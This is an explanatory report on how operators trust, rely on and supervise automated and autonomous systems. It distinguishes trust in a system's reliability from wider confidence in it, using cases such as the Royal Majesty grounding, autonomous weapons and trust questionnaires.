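# Operator trust in automated and autonomous systems: trust in reliability and confidence in the system

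## What does an operator of an automated system do, and where does trust come in?

Operator trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person supervising an automated system expects it to serve their goals when they cannot be sure it will and stand to lose if it does not. The operator may be a pilot using an autopilot, a technician in a chemical plant's control room, an officer in charge of an automated weapon, or a programmer overseeing an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps). Each must repeatedly decide whether to let the machine carry on or to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that decision since the 1980s, mostly in simplified laboratory versions of plants and vehicles and partly in real cockpits, ships and factories.

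### From controlling a process to supervising it

A worker who controls a process by hand observes it directly, acts on it and sees the result. Automation takes over the acting and much of the observing. Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, studied this change in three paper mills, among other workplaces, for her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, recounts that pulp operators who used to check the pulp first-hand had to learn to monitor a computer instead. In the control room of the Piney Wood mill, workers sat at terminals that displayed the state of the process. One interviewee compared working with the computer to "driving down the highway with your lights out and someone else pushing the accelerator".

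Engineers call the new job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. In a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Thomas Sheridan splits the work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Most of this work is monitoring. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens the machine to a talented assistant whose supervisor has to work out what state things are in before deciding whether the assistant needs help. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the job that can result as one with very high responsibility and very little to do.

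The operator's job is harder than it sounds. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Besides monitoring, that usually means taking over when something goes wrong. But manual skills fade without use, and a person who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in at once can act only on minimal information.

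Trust comes into monitoring because the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person can, and can take more variables into account. According to Bainbridge, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable", and if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator could base that assessment on. The operator still has to decide whether to leave the machine running or switch it off. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust between people and on trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides this choice when a system is too complex to understand completely and the situation calls for something that no procedure covers.

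Lee and See count as automation any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. "Autonomous" describes systems further along the same range, which make more choices between one human decision and the next, and make them in more varied conditions. A thermostat responds to one measurement in one way. A ship's autopilot corrects for wind and current without instruction, but a person chose the track it follows. An AI agent with a goal and no fixed list of steps selects its own steps. Researchers have drawn up scales for this range, including one with ten levels. A more autonomous system tends to give its operator fewer natural points at which to check it, and to behave more often in ways that nobody specified in advance.

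### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is a property of the machine, measured by how often it performs a given task correctly under stated conditions. A reliability figure applies only to those conditions. For example, an autopilot may hold its course on 999 out of 1,000 voyages with a working satellite signal, but that figure can't be used to predict how it will perform without one.

Trust is a state of the operator. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator would not need trust if the outcome were certain or if nothing of theirs depended on the machine.

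An operator relies on an automated system by letting it perform the task or by following its advice. Reliance often comes in degrees, since a complex system has many modes and an operator may use only some of them. Lee and See nonetheless treat reliance as binary to keep the discussion manageable.

Earlier researchers defined trust in different ways. Some treated it as an expectation. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed the most widely used definition in 1995, for trust between people. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. Others identified it with the state of vulnerability that follows from acting. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For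 example, a boiler operator might believe that the automatic controller has kept the pressure in range all month. Because of this belief, the operator forms an attitude, trust in the controller, then intends to leave it in charge during tonight's start-up, and finally leaves it on. The operator's beliefs can concern what the system has done, how it works or what its designers built it for.

Operators may not use an automated system even when they trust it. Their intention to use it also depends on other attitudes, such as how heavy the workload feels, how much effort the system takes to engage, how risky the situation seems and how confident they are of doing the job themselves. A boiler operator may trust the controller completely and still decide not to spend ten minutes setting it up for five minutes of work. Even operators who firmly intend to use the automation can fail to do so, because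 a fault develops faster than anyone can engage it or because they configure it incorrectly.

Operators can also rely on a system without trusting it. An operator with three other tasks may leave a controller running despite doubting it, because they are too busy to take over. The Christian Science Monitor reports that some workers in Zuboff's study depended on a machine they did not trust. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981), which draws on earlier fieldwork, describes a data analyst at a large bank who got most of her information from a central system but had little or no faith in it. She often repeated its calculations by hand before putting them in a report, and her reports took almost twice as long as they should have.

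Such cases are the main reason to distinguish trust from reliance. If trust meant reliance, the overloaded operator would count as trusting the controller, and the boiler operator who could not be bothered to set it up would count as distrusting it. Both descriptions would be wrong, and a manager who acted on them would try to fix the wrong problem. Because trust and reliance differ, operators' behaviour does not directly show how much they trust a system.

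### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its names for the two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to miss failures or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. (They added a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the people who must work with the result.)

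The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of misuse. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The weather was clear and the sea calm, but the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, though damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the accident to a loose cable.

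About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna had separated far enough to cut off the satellite signal. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading, but does not account for drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second, showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen, and flagged its data as invalid. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag, so it kept steering by increasingly inaccurate positions while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

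The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS was now also doing dead reckoning from the same speed and compass inputs, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly. A separate radio navigation receiver, the Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer, who had the last watch, did not consult it because he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed.

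Evidence of the error was also visible from the ship. The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without checking by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The board said the officers were "sailing the map display" and found that the crew had failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours.

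Trust does not explain all of this. The board's finding of probable cause lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first, followed by the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the system's design and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's inaction. The board wrote only that the officers "may have believed" that after three and a half years of reliable service the GPS made a second source of position unnecessary. Their testimony suggested that they thought the GPS was better than the other instruments. This is decent evidence of misplaced trust, though investigators had to infer the attitude afterwards from what the officers did and said.

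Disuse seldom produces an accident report, so accounts of it tend to be less detailed. Lee and See take their example from the paper mills Zuboff studied, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits. Calling this disuse assumes that the controllers would have worked well enough to deserve reliance, since an operator who switches off a bad controller has made no mistake.

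Disuse, like misuse, can have causes other than the operator's opinion of how well the machine works. In Zuboff's 1981 fieldwork, one bank installed a system to take over routine credit calculations from its analysts. Six months later, none of the twenty analysts had ever used it. "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" one of them asked. They had no experience of its errors, but they objected to its intrusion on the part of the job that they valued. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She linked this to how much skilled people value their skill, including the knowledge that they can take over if they must.

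Often, though, operators do neglect a system because they distrust it, and with good reason. Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous condition arises in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous hours but also in 1% of safe ones. Over 1,000 hours, the operator will hear about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who begins to ignore that alarm is responding to real experience, but will eventually ignore a true alarm as well.

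### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Misuse and disuse depend partly on how well an operator's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe this match along three dimensions, and an invented example shows how they differ. A grower has three greenhouses, each with its own automatic controller that makes one watering decision and one heating decision a day. For simple arithmetic, the grower's trust in a controller is the number of decisions out of 100 that they expect it to get right, although trust as an attitude is more than a forecast.

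Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the system's capability. Suppose an irrigation controller gets 80 decisions in 100 right. If the grower expects it to get about 80 right, the grower's trust is well calibrated. A grower who expects 95 overtrusts the controller and will probably skip checks that the plants need. A grower who expects only 50 distrusts it and will water by hand on many days when the controller would have got it right.

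Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the three controllers get 95, 80 and 50 out of 100 decisions right, and the grower's trust in them is 78, 75 and 72. Both sets of numbers average 75, so the grower looks well calibrated overall. But the best and worst controllers differ by 45 points in capability and only 6 in trust. The grower will therefore check the worst controller only slightly more often than the best, and the plants in the third greenhouse will suffer from the mistakes that go unnoticed.

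Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular time (temporal specificity). The second controller, which makes 80 correct decisions in 100, might get 99 right on heating and only 61 on watering. A grower who trusts the whole controller at 80 has low functional specificity, because that figure is correct overall but 19 points too low for heating and 19 too high for watering. If salt crusts over the moisture probe, watering might fall to 20 correct decisions in 100 until someone cleans the probe. A grower with high temporal specificity trusts the watering less during that time and more again afterwards. One with low temporal specificity keeps trusting the watering at its long-run figure of 61, and so overtrusts it while the probe is crusted.

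The Royal Majesty's officers made a mistake of this last kind. The GPS had been accurate and reliable for three and a half years, so their high opinion of it was mostly justified over that period. Its capability dropped sharply within an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda, but their trust did not change. The equipment did little to alert them. According to the NTSB, the central console's display did not change perceptibly when it switched from satellite positions to estimated ones.

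## How does trust in a system's reliability differ from confidence in the system?

An operator who trusts a system's reliability expects it to keep succeeding about as often as it has before. An operator who has confidence in the system is willing to depend on it for a particular outcome, after considering its purpose, its limits, how current conditions differ from earlier ones, and who built and maintains it. The system's record of success is part of that wider judgement and often the main part, but an operator can have trust or confidence without the other.

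Suppose a hospital uses a drone to fly blood samples from a clinic to its roof. The drone has landed correctly on all 300 of its flights. One evening, snow starts to fall just before the drone is due to leave with an irreplaceable sample. The technician supervising the flights thinks as highly of the drone's record as ever, but sends the sample by car because none of the 300 landings took place in snow.

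The technician's judgement about snow could be seen as a second estimate of reliability, since the technician could put a number on the chance of a good landing. But there are no snowy landings to count, so the number would have to come from reasoning about how the drone finds the pad. The decision also depends on the cargo. A technician who put the chance at 90% might well send a replaceable sample by air and an irreplaceable one by road.

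### What 300 successes establish

If one landing does not affect the next, the drone's record of 300 landings without a failure lets a statistician put its failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A drone that fails on a fraction p of its landings has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n landings without a failure. For a drone that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 such landings is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which is slightly less than one in 20. For a drone that fails 2% of the time, it is about one in 430.

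Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials approximates this ceiling well once there are a few dozen trials. Getting the ceiling down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean landings. Ten clean landings only show that the failure rate is probably below 26%. A single failure among the 300 landings would have raised the ceiling from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this drone's failure rate is below 1%. To claim that, the technician would also have to say how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. Someone who had considered every rate equally likely would arrive at almost exactly 95%, but someone with good reason to doubt the drone would arrive at a lower figure.

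The calculation is also valid only if future landings resemble the test landings. Suppose snow will cover the pad on 5% of future flights, and the drone will fail on half of those. Its overall failure rate will then be at least 2.5%, more than double the calculated ceiling of 1%. If the 300 test landings had been a random sample of the same weather, about 15 would have been in snow, and the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 1 in 2,000. But the hospital ran its tests in summer. Another 300 summer landings without a failure would halve the ceiling to 0.5% but provide no evidence about how the drone lands in snow.

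### Rival labels

Researchers who draw this distinction disagree on terms, and some reverse the meanings of "trust" and "confidence" used here. The clearest example is Adams (2005), *Trust vs. Confidence*, a theoretical paper for Canada's defence research organisation. Adams examined whether laboratory research on confidence could help explain trust in military settings. In that research, by Baranski and Petrusic, people made a simple perceptual judgement, such as whether two lines were parallel, and then rated their certainty from 0 (sure they were wrong) through 50 (a guess) to 100 (sure they were right).

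Adams compares confidence and trust along five dimensions, starting with what the judgement is about. Confidence has one specific target, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a person will arrive on time. Trust can begin that narrowly, but it usually becomes part of a broader picture of what someone is like.

Adams's next dimension is "attributional abstraction", meaning how far someone goes beyond what they have observed to explain it. There is little to explain about two lines, but someone who sees a colleague keep a promise can infer why, and then predict what the colleague will do in a new situation. Adams argues that trust often begins with observation and only later requires a "leap of faith", so she disagrees with writers who conclude that confidence rests on reason and trust on faith.

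People also base confidence and trust on different information. The most relevant information for confidence is base rates and prior probabilities, that is, how often such things happen. For trust, people use their other life experience, emotions and motives as well.

The fourth dimension is context. Adams holds that confidence needs only a decision to be confident about, while trust arises only when someone faces risk, uncertainty and vulnerability and depends on someone else. In her example, estimating whether a person will arrive on time for a scheduled meeting is a confidence judgement if the outcome doesn't affect the person estimating. Waiting for a friend involves trust, because the friend's lateness would spoil one's evening and might show what sort of friend they are.

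Last, Adams lists the tasks in which researchers typically find each judgement: perceptual discrimination for confidence, and forming an impression of another person for trust. This describes two research traditions more than a difference between two attitudes. A plant operator deciding whether to leave a controller running is doing neither task.

Adams uses "trust" to mean something close to what this report calls confidence in the system. Her "confidence" corresponds to perceived reliability, since it doesn't require anything to be at stake. Trust in reliability forms when an operator with something to lose relies on that estimate alone. Adams writes that even a combination of many confidence judgements is not a trust judgement until someone integrates the information and extends it beyond the cases observed. The drone's summer landings support her claim.

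Some of her contrasts are weaker than others. She suggests that confidence in Baranski's sense depends on how many pieces of evidence there are, regardless of their importance, whereas one serious violation can turn trust into distrust. The published text then includes a comment apparently left over from a draft: "NOT SURE THAT I AGREE WITH THIS." The doubt seems fair, because someone estimating a probability can give one piece of evidence more weight than another. Her whole argument is also conceptual, and data are needed to show whether questionnaires measure two attitudes or one.

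In his 1988 essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann instead distinguished trust from confidence by whether people recognise that they are taking a risk. As Adams summarises him, both are positive expectations that may be disappointed, but a person who trusts has recognised and accepted the risk beforehand. Allegra Lab's *Trust* adds that trust in Luhmann's sense requires alternatives to choose between, while confidence is an older attitude that people take more for granted.

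Neither of Luhmann's terms matches trust in a system's reliability or confidence in the system, because an operator can make both judgements with or without noticing the risk. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on without ever considering that it could fail has confidence in Luhmann's sense. A pilot who knows that it sometimes fails, considers flying by hand and leaves it on anyway has trust in his sense. Both pilots have trust under Lee and See's definition, which requires the situation to be uncertain but does not require the operator to notice. Adams uses Luhmann to support her claim that trust requires risk to be present, but a risk can be present without being recognised. For example, the officers of the Royal Majesty were in danger for more than a day but showed little sign of recognising it.

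Muir (1994), an early researcher on trust in automation whom Adams quotes, used "confidence" more narrowly still. For Muir it "is a qualifier which is associated with a particular prediction". A technician who has seen 10 good landings and one who has seen 300 may both predict that the next will succeed, but the second can be much surer of it. Muir's confidence is thus the operator's certainty about their own estimate of reliability, and it resembles the statistician's 95%. (The word has two further uses in this field, for operators' belief in their own skill and for the certainty that a system reports about its output.)

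Other authors mostly follow Adams's usage. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) describes trust as what people need when they cannot predict behaviour and so cannot have confidence. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary on AI in military planning, contrasts trust that develops through continuous interaction with "passive confidence in a model's reliability". Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, an article about autonomous weapons, use "trust" for both concepts, but distinguish trust that depends only on predictability and reliability from a deeper, interpersonal kind. In the slides of their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these thin and thick trust.

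| | Judgement from the record of successes | Wider judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms used here | Trust in reliability | Confidence in the system |
| Adams | Confidence | Trust |
| Roff and Danks | Thin trust | Thick trust |
| Pfaff | Passive confidence | Trust |

According to Adams, some people in the armed forces prefer the word "confidence" because "trust" sounds "touchy feely" to them. A soldier who reports trust or confidence in a vehicle may therefore mean either judgement.

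### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that can support trust in automation into three kinds, following a 1992 distinction by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliably and predictably it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

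The hospital's technician can use all three kinds of information. The 300 landings are evidence about performance. If the technician also knows that the drone finds the pad by using a camera to look for a painted cross, that knowledge of process suggests that snow will be a problem, even if no landing has failed yet. If the manufacturer designed the drone for small parcels in a dry climate, that information about purpose is another reason to hesitate to use it for irreplaceable blood in winter. Trust in reliability is based on only part of the evidence about performance, while confidence in the system is based on all three kinds of information.

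The scheme comes from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified the grounds of trust as ability, integrity and benevolence. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) studied close relationships and found predictability, dependability and faith. Lee and See fit these and a dozen other lists into their three categories, including Zuboff's account of workers who went from trial and error to understanding and then to a leap of faith. The lists fit partly because the categories are broad. "Process", for instance, includes integrity, openness and tactfulness, and tactfulness is hard to define for a machine such as a pump controller.

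Trust with several grounds tends to be more stable than trust with only one. Lee and See cite research in which trust with a single basis was volatile, and in which trust in a person's motives was less fragile than trust in their reliable behaviour alone. For example, a technician who knows only the drone's record cannot interpret a first bad landing, and must lower their estimate of its reliability for every kind of flight. A technician who also knows about the camera can check whether the sun was shining straight into it. If it was, they can lower their estimate for landings at that hour and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

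Operators can also infer one ground for trust from another. An operator who watches a system perform can guess how it works, and then infer what its designers wanted from how it works, or reason in the other direction. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict. Lee and See give the example of a manager whose actions contradict their stated intentions, which is especially damaging. The same could happen if a maker advertises its drone as putting safety first but the drone lands in high winds to keep to a schedule.

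Most of this evidence concerns trust between people, and Lee and See suggest it may explain why trust in automation is sometimes robust and sometimes fragile. Stable trust also has drawbacks. An operator with a good explanation for every failure may keep trusting a system that has become worse, and the designers' explanations can be wrong.

Operators also care about the people behind a system. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that US service members' trust in AI-enhanced military technologies depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Oversight does not change a system's past record, so service members who care about it presumably want to know who will catch the faults that the record does not show.

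### Thin and thick trust in autonomous weapons

Trust in a system's reliability and confidence in the system differ most when the system chooses its own actions in changing conditions. Heather Roff and David Danks made this argument about weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, respond to shifts in context, and plan beyond an immediate goal. They expected such weapons in the near future.

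Roff and Danks define thin trust as knowing what the trusted party will do, which works only in familiar contexts. Thick trust is knowing why they will do it, so that one can anticipate their behaviour in contexts new to both sides. Soldiers need only thin trust in ordinary equipment. A rifle works for mechanical reasons, and a soldier can use one safely without thinking about them as long as it fires predictably. But soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battlefield conditions change quickly and training cannot cover them all.

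Thin trust in an autonomous weapon is difficult because the weapon can behave in new ways even in familiar contexts, which is much of what makes it autonomous. Thick trust is difficult because the weapon lacks human beliefs, desires and reasons, so the concepts that soldiers use to understand each other may not apply to it, especially if it learns. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy means less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

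The argument needs another premise to get from unpredictable actions to unreliable results. People who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat them. Similarly, a tester could in principle measure how often an autonomous weapon hits only lawful targets without being able to predict its route to any of them. The missing premise is that conditions in war change. Chess has the same rules in every game, but the next battlefield may differ from all the test ranges, in which case the measured rate is no longer a guide to how the weapon will perform.

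In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a commander who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or what it will classify as hostile. He says explanation and transparency are valuable because an operator in a novel situation needs to know what the system prioritises and what actions it has available. This is a more modest version of thick trust. It requires only that someone can find out what the weapon is trying to bring about and describe it in terms the operator can use, not that the weapon has beliefs like a soldier's.

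In their 2018 article, Roff and Danks conclude that the military's present ways of buying, training with and deploying equipment leave soldiers no route to this deeper trust. Their slides propose three changes, and suggest that all of them may be necessary:

- A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as dog handlers do.
- The whole unit could train with the weapon, starting in boot camp or on low-stakes missions.
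- The military could change how it develops and acquires such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

All three would give soldiers more experience of the weapon, and experience can support either judgement. A handler who has worked with one machine for a year may have learned what it tends to do in 50 kinds of situation without learning why. That knowledge is enough for a 51st kind only if the handler has found a pattern that also holds there.

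*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* takes a less sweeping position. It accepts that unreliable or unpredictable weapons could endanger people whom the laws of war protect, but argues that this limits how, when and where militaries may use such weapons and doesn't support a blanket conclusion. The two positions are compatible if some uses are narrow enough. A weapon that defends a ship against incoming missiles in open sea faces far fewer unexpected situations than one that patrols a city, so thin trust might be sufficient for it.

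Pfaff finds a different limit to reliability in AI systems that produce plans. When a system classifies enemy vehicles, people can in principle check its answers, count the errors and retrain it. Plans can't be checked this way, because a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation. He proposes judging whether the people and machines together represent the situation well, reason plausibly about it and correct themselves as it changes. Pfaff may be too pessimistic about measurement, since an army could score a planning system over hundreds of exercises even if no single score were conclusive. But exercises are also test conditions, and a real enemy may behave differently.

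### Three systems that separate the judgements

If reliability means how often a meter gives the correct flow, a flow meter in a chemical plant that always reads exactly 5% too high has zero reliability. Yet an operator who knows about the error can divide each reading by 1.05 and rely on the result when making a batch. Lee and See report experimental evidence that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced operators' trust more than a large but constant error, and that people rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand.

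The operator can depend on the meter because they know how it goes wrong. The meter would count as fully reliable if its task were defined as giving a reading 5% above the true flow, but only someone who already understood the error would define the task that way. The same meter would badly mislead a new operator who had not heard about the error.

The second system is reliable in its tests and then meets conditions that the tests left out. Snow creates such conditions for the hospital's drone by chance, but an opponent can create them on purpose. In the Increment interview, Danks describes how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make the perception systems of many self-driving cars misread it as a speed limit sign. The tape changes only the car's surroundings, not its software or data. A test team could have shown the system 10,000 ordinary stop signs without finding the weakness. Even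 tests drawn at random from real roads would give the wrong failure rate for a road where someone is looking for signs that the system misreads.

The system may not warn the operator that conditions have changed. Danks observes that engineers are very good at building systems that are highly reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at detecting which context they are in. The operator then has to notice the change, which requires knowing what the tests covered as well as their results.

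The third system executed correctly. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes a decision support system that some US units in Iraq used to choose the safest routes for convoys. It based its recommendations on reports of attacks and other incidents. It once recommended a road where attackers then hit a convoy and killed American soldiers. The road had been among the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it. As a result, there were no recent convoy attacks to record, and the road came to look safe.

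On Pfaff's account the system did what its data and rules required. It reliably found roads with few recent attacks, which was a different goal from finding roads where an attack was unlikely. Checking its output against its own database would have confirmed every recommendation. An operator needed to ask what the system was counting, and why the count for that road was low. (Pfaff calls it a very rudimentary system, and a modern one might divide attacks by the number of convoys. It would still have little to go on for a road that nobody used.)

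The case also complicates purpose as a ground of trust. Lee and See define purpose in terms of what the designers intended. These designers presumably intended to keep soldiers alive, and the operators were using the system for that. The failure came from a mismatch between this intention and the quantity the system worked with, so knowing only that the designers meant well would not have made an operator safer. To judge a system's purpose, operators need to know what it actually works toward as well as what it is for.

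### Whether trust applies to machines at all

Some philosophers would object to any talk of trusting a system, because they think only people can be trusted. Adams quotes Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2004), who argued that trust essentially involves attributing intentions, whereas reliance and confidence do not. One can rely on a bridge or have confidence in it, but "trust, in contrast, relates only to people". People can feel betrayed by someone who breaks a promise to them, but a bridge that collapses has not let them down in the same sense, though they may be angry with the engineer.

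*Trust in the face of uncertainty* makes a similar distinction within social science. Trust in other people concerns what they will choose to do, while trust in institutions and systems concerns performance and reliability. People probably experience the two quite differently, and the work advises against combining them in one empirical analysis.

The objection may still apply to more capable machines. Pfaff argues in his 2020 article that the output of an AI system lacks intention, citing a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man in a room receives Chinese characters and uses a rule book to decide which characters to send back. With a complex enough rule book, he could pass for a fluent speaker without understanding a word. He does not intend what the characters mean, so he is indifferent to their meaning. Pfaff also cites John Haugeland's remark that humans differ from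 such systems because they "give a damn". On this view, an AI system can be useful to its operator but cannot care what happens to them, and caring is a large part of what people look for when deciding whom to trust. Searle's argument has many critics, some of whom hold that the man and the rule book together might understand what the man alone does not.

Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own, but offer two replies. The first is that people design automation for a purpose, so it embodies its designers' intentions. An operator who trusts an autopilot's purpose is then trusting its engineers, who can deceive or neglect others. This reply works better for a thermostat than for a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down. Pfaff notes that some AI systems store part of what determines their responses in the connection strengths of a neural network, which human operators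 cannot read as they could read code. The designers' intentions are a weaker guide to such a system because the designers may not have foreseen what it learned.

The other reply is that people attribute intentions to machines, especially sophisticated ones that speak. Whether or not they are right, this matters for research on what operators do, because an operator who takes a talking assistant for a well-meaning colleague will behave differently from one who takes it for a calculator.

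Experiments suggest that people respond to machines partly as they respond to each other. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), whose participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The pump's controller was always the same automatic one, but some participants believed it was another person. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the pump was badly controlled. But participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed person, though not to the machine, depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others. In a separate study, people played a repeated game that rewards cooperation. One brain region responded to cooperation from both human and computer partners, while another responded only to humans. Playing a game is quite different from supervising a plant, but both results would be expected if trust in machines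 shares some of its psychology with trust in people but is not mutual.

Adams rejects Ullmann-Margalit's division for another reason, which is that she thinks the kind of judgement matters more than the kind of thing being judged. People can simply estimate the probability that a teammate will be on time. They can also form a view of an automated system that goes well beyond base rates, and it makes sense to call that view trust. This seems right for the systems described above. The technician who asks how the drone finds the pad and the officer who asks what the route planner counts are doing more than estimating a frequency, and neither has to assume that the machine cares about them.

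Ullmann-Margalit could accept most of this in different terms, since she allows that people have confidence in bridges. Her objection still applies to responsibility, because a machine, unlike a person who accepts someone's trust, cannot be held accountable for abusing it. In the Increment interview, Danks says that in modern Western militaries the person who deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if it goes wrong. He considers this a strong reason for militaries not to use such weapons unless they really trust them.

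## Can measurements tell the two apart?

Measurements distinguish an operator's trust from their reliance fairly clearly, but they have not shown that trust in a system's reliability and confidence in the system are different attitudes. Researchers ask operators to estimate how often the system is right, ask them to rate their trust on a questionnaire, and log behaviour, such as how often operators use the system, agree with it or check it. For example, the technician who supervises the hospital's drone might estimate that it lands correctly 98 times in 100, rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7, and send 40 of the month's 50 samples by air. The estimate measures perceived reliability and the number of samples sent by air measures reliance, but what the trust rating measures depends on what the questionnaire asks.

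### Trust questionnaires

Researchers have used more than 30 measures of trust, according to a literature review cited in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) built the most often cited scale from people's judgements of how closely various words relate to trust. Operators rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive". Researchers can combine all 12 ratings into one score or score trust and distrust separately.

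A single score on this scale mixes the two judgements. Dependability mostly concerns the system's record, while integrity and deception concern its purpose or the people behind it. An operator who thinks a system works well but doubts its maker could get the same score as one who thinks the reverse. One of the trust statements, "I am familiar with the system", doesn't measure trust, since an operator who knows from long experience that a system is bad would agree with it. The distrust statements also come first, which may influence how people answer the rest.

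Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, also from 2000, divides trust into a cognitive part and an affective part. The cognitive part covers how reliable, technically competent and understandable the system seems. A typical statement is "The system analyzes problems consistently". The affective part covers faith in the system and personal attachment to it. One faith statement is "When I am uncertain about a decision, I believe the system rather than myself".

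Madsen and Gregor's division resembles the one between trust in reliability and confidence in the system but does not match it. They put understanding how a system works on the cognitive side with reliability, although such understanding is a ground for confidence in the system. Another faith statement is that the operator feels certain the system will solve a difficult problem even with no reason to expect it to. The technician who kept the drone out of the snow would reject that statement because they had thought carefully about the drone's limits. A high faith score may therefore indicate overtrust more than well-founded confidence.

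A newer questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, comes closer to separating the two. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with nine statements about four things: the system's competence, its benevolence towards the user, the risk of using it, and whether legal, contractual or physical safeguards support it. A researcher could compare the competence score with the other three, although the trust score is usually the average of all nine statements.

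Beltrão and colleagues also tried to work out what a given score means. They showed 938 people videos about police facial recognition or biometric payment, then asked them to complete the scale and choose one of seven phrases, from complete distrust to complete trust. In the smaller of their two samples, people who chose neighbouring phrases often had similar scores, so the researchers merged the seven phrases into four. They suggest that people who trust a system completely may be overtrusting it, but researchers can't tell this from a score without also measuring what the system can do.

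### Perceived and actual reliability

Perceived reliability is easier to check, because researchers can compare an operator's estimate with a count of the system's correct answers. Patton cites several experiments in which people underestimated how reliable a system was. People still notice differences in reliability, and will use a system that is right 80% of the time more than one that is right 60%.

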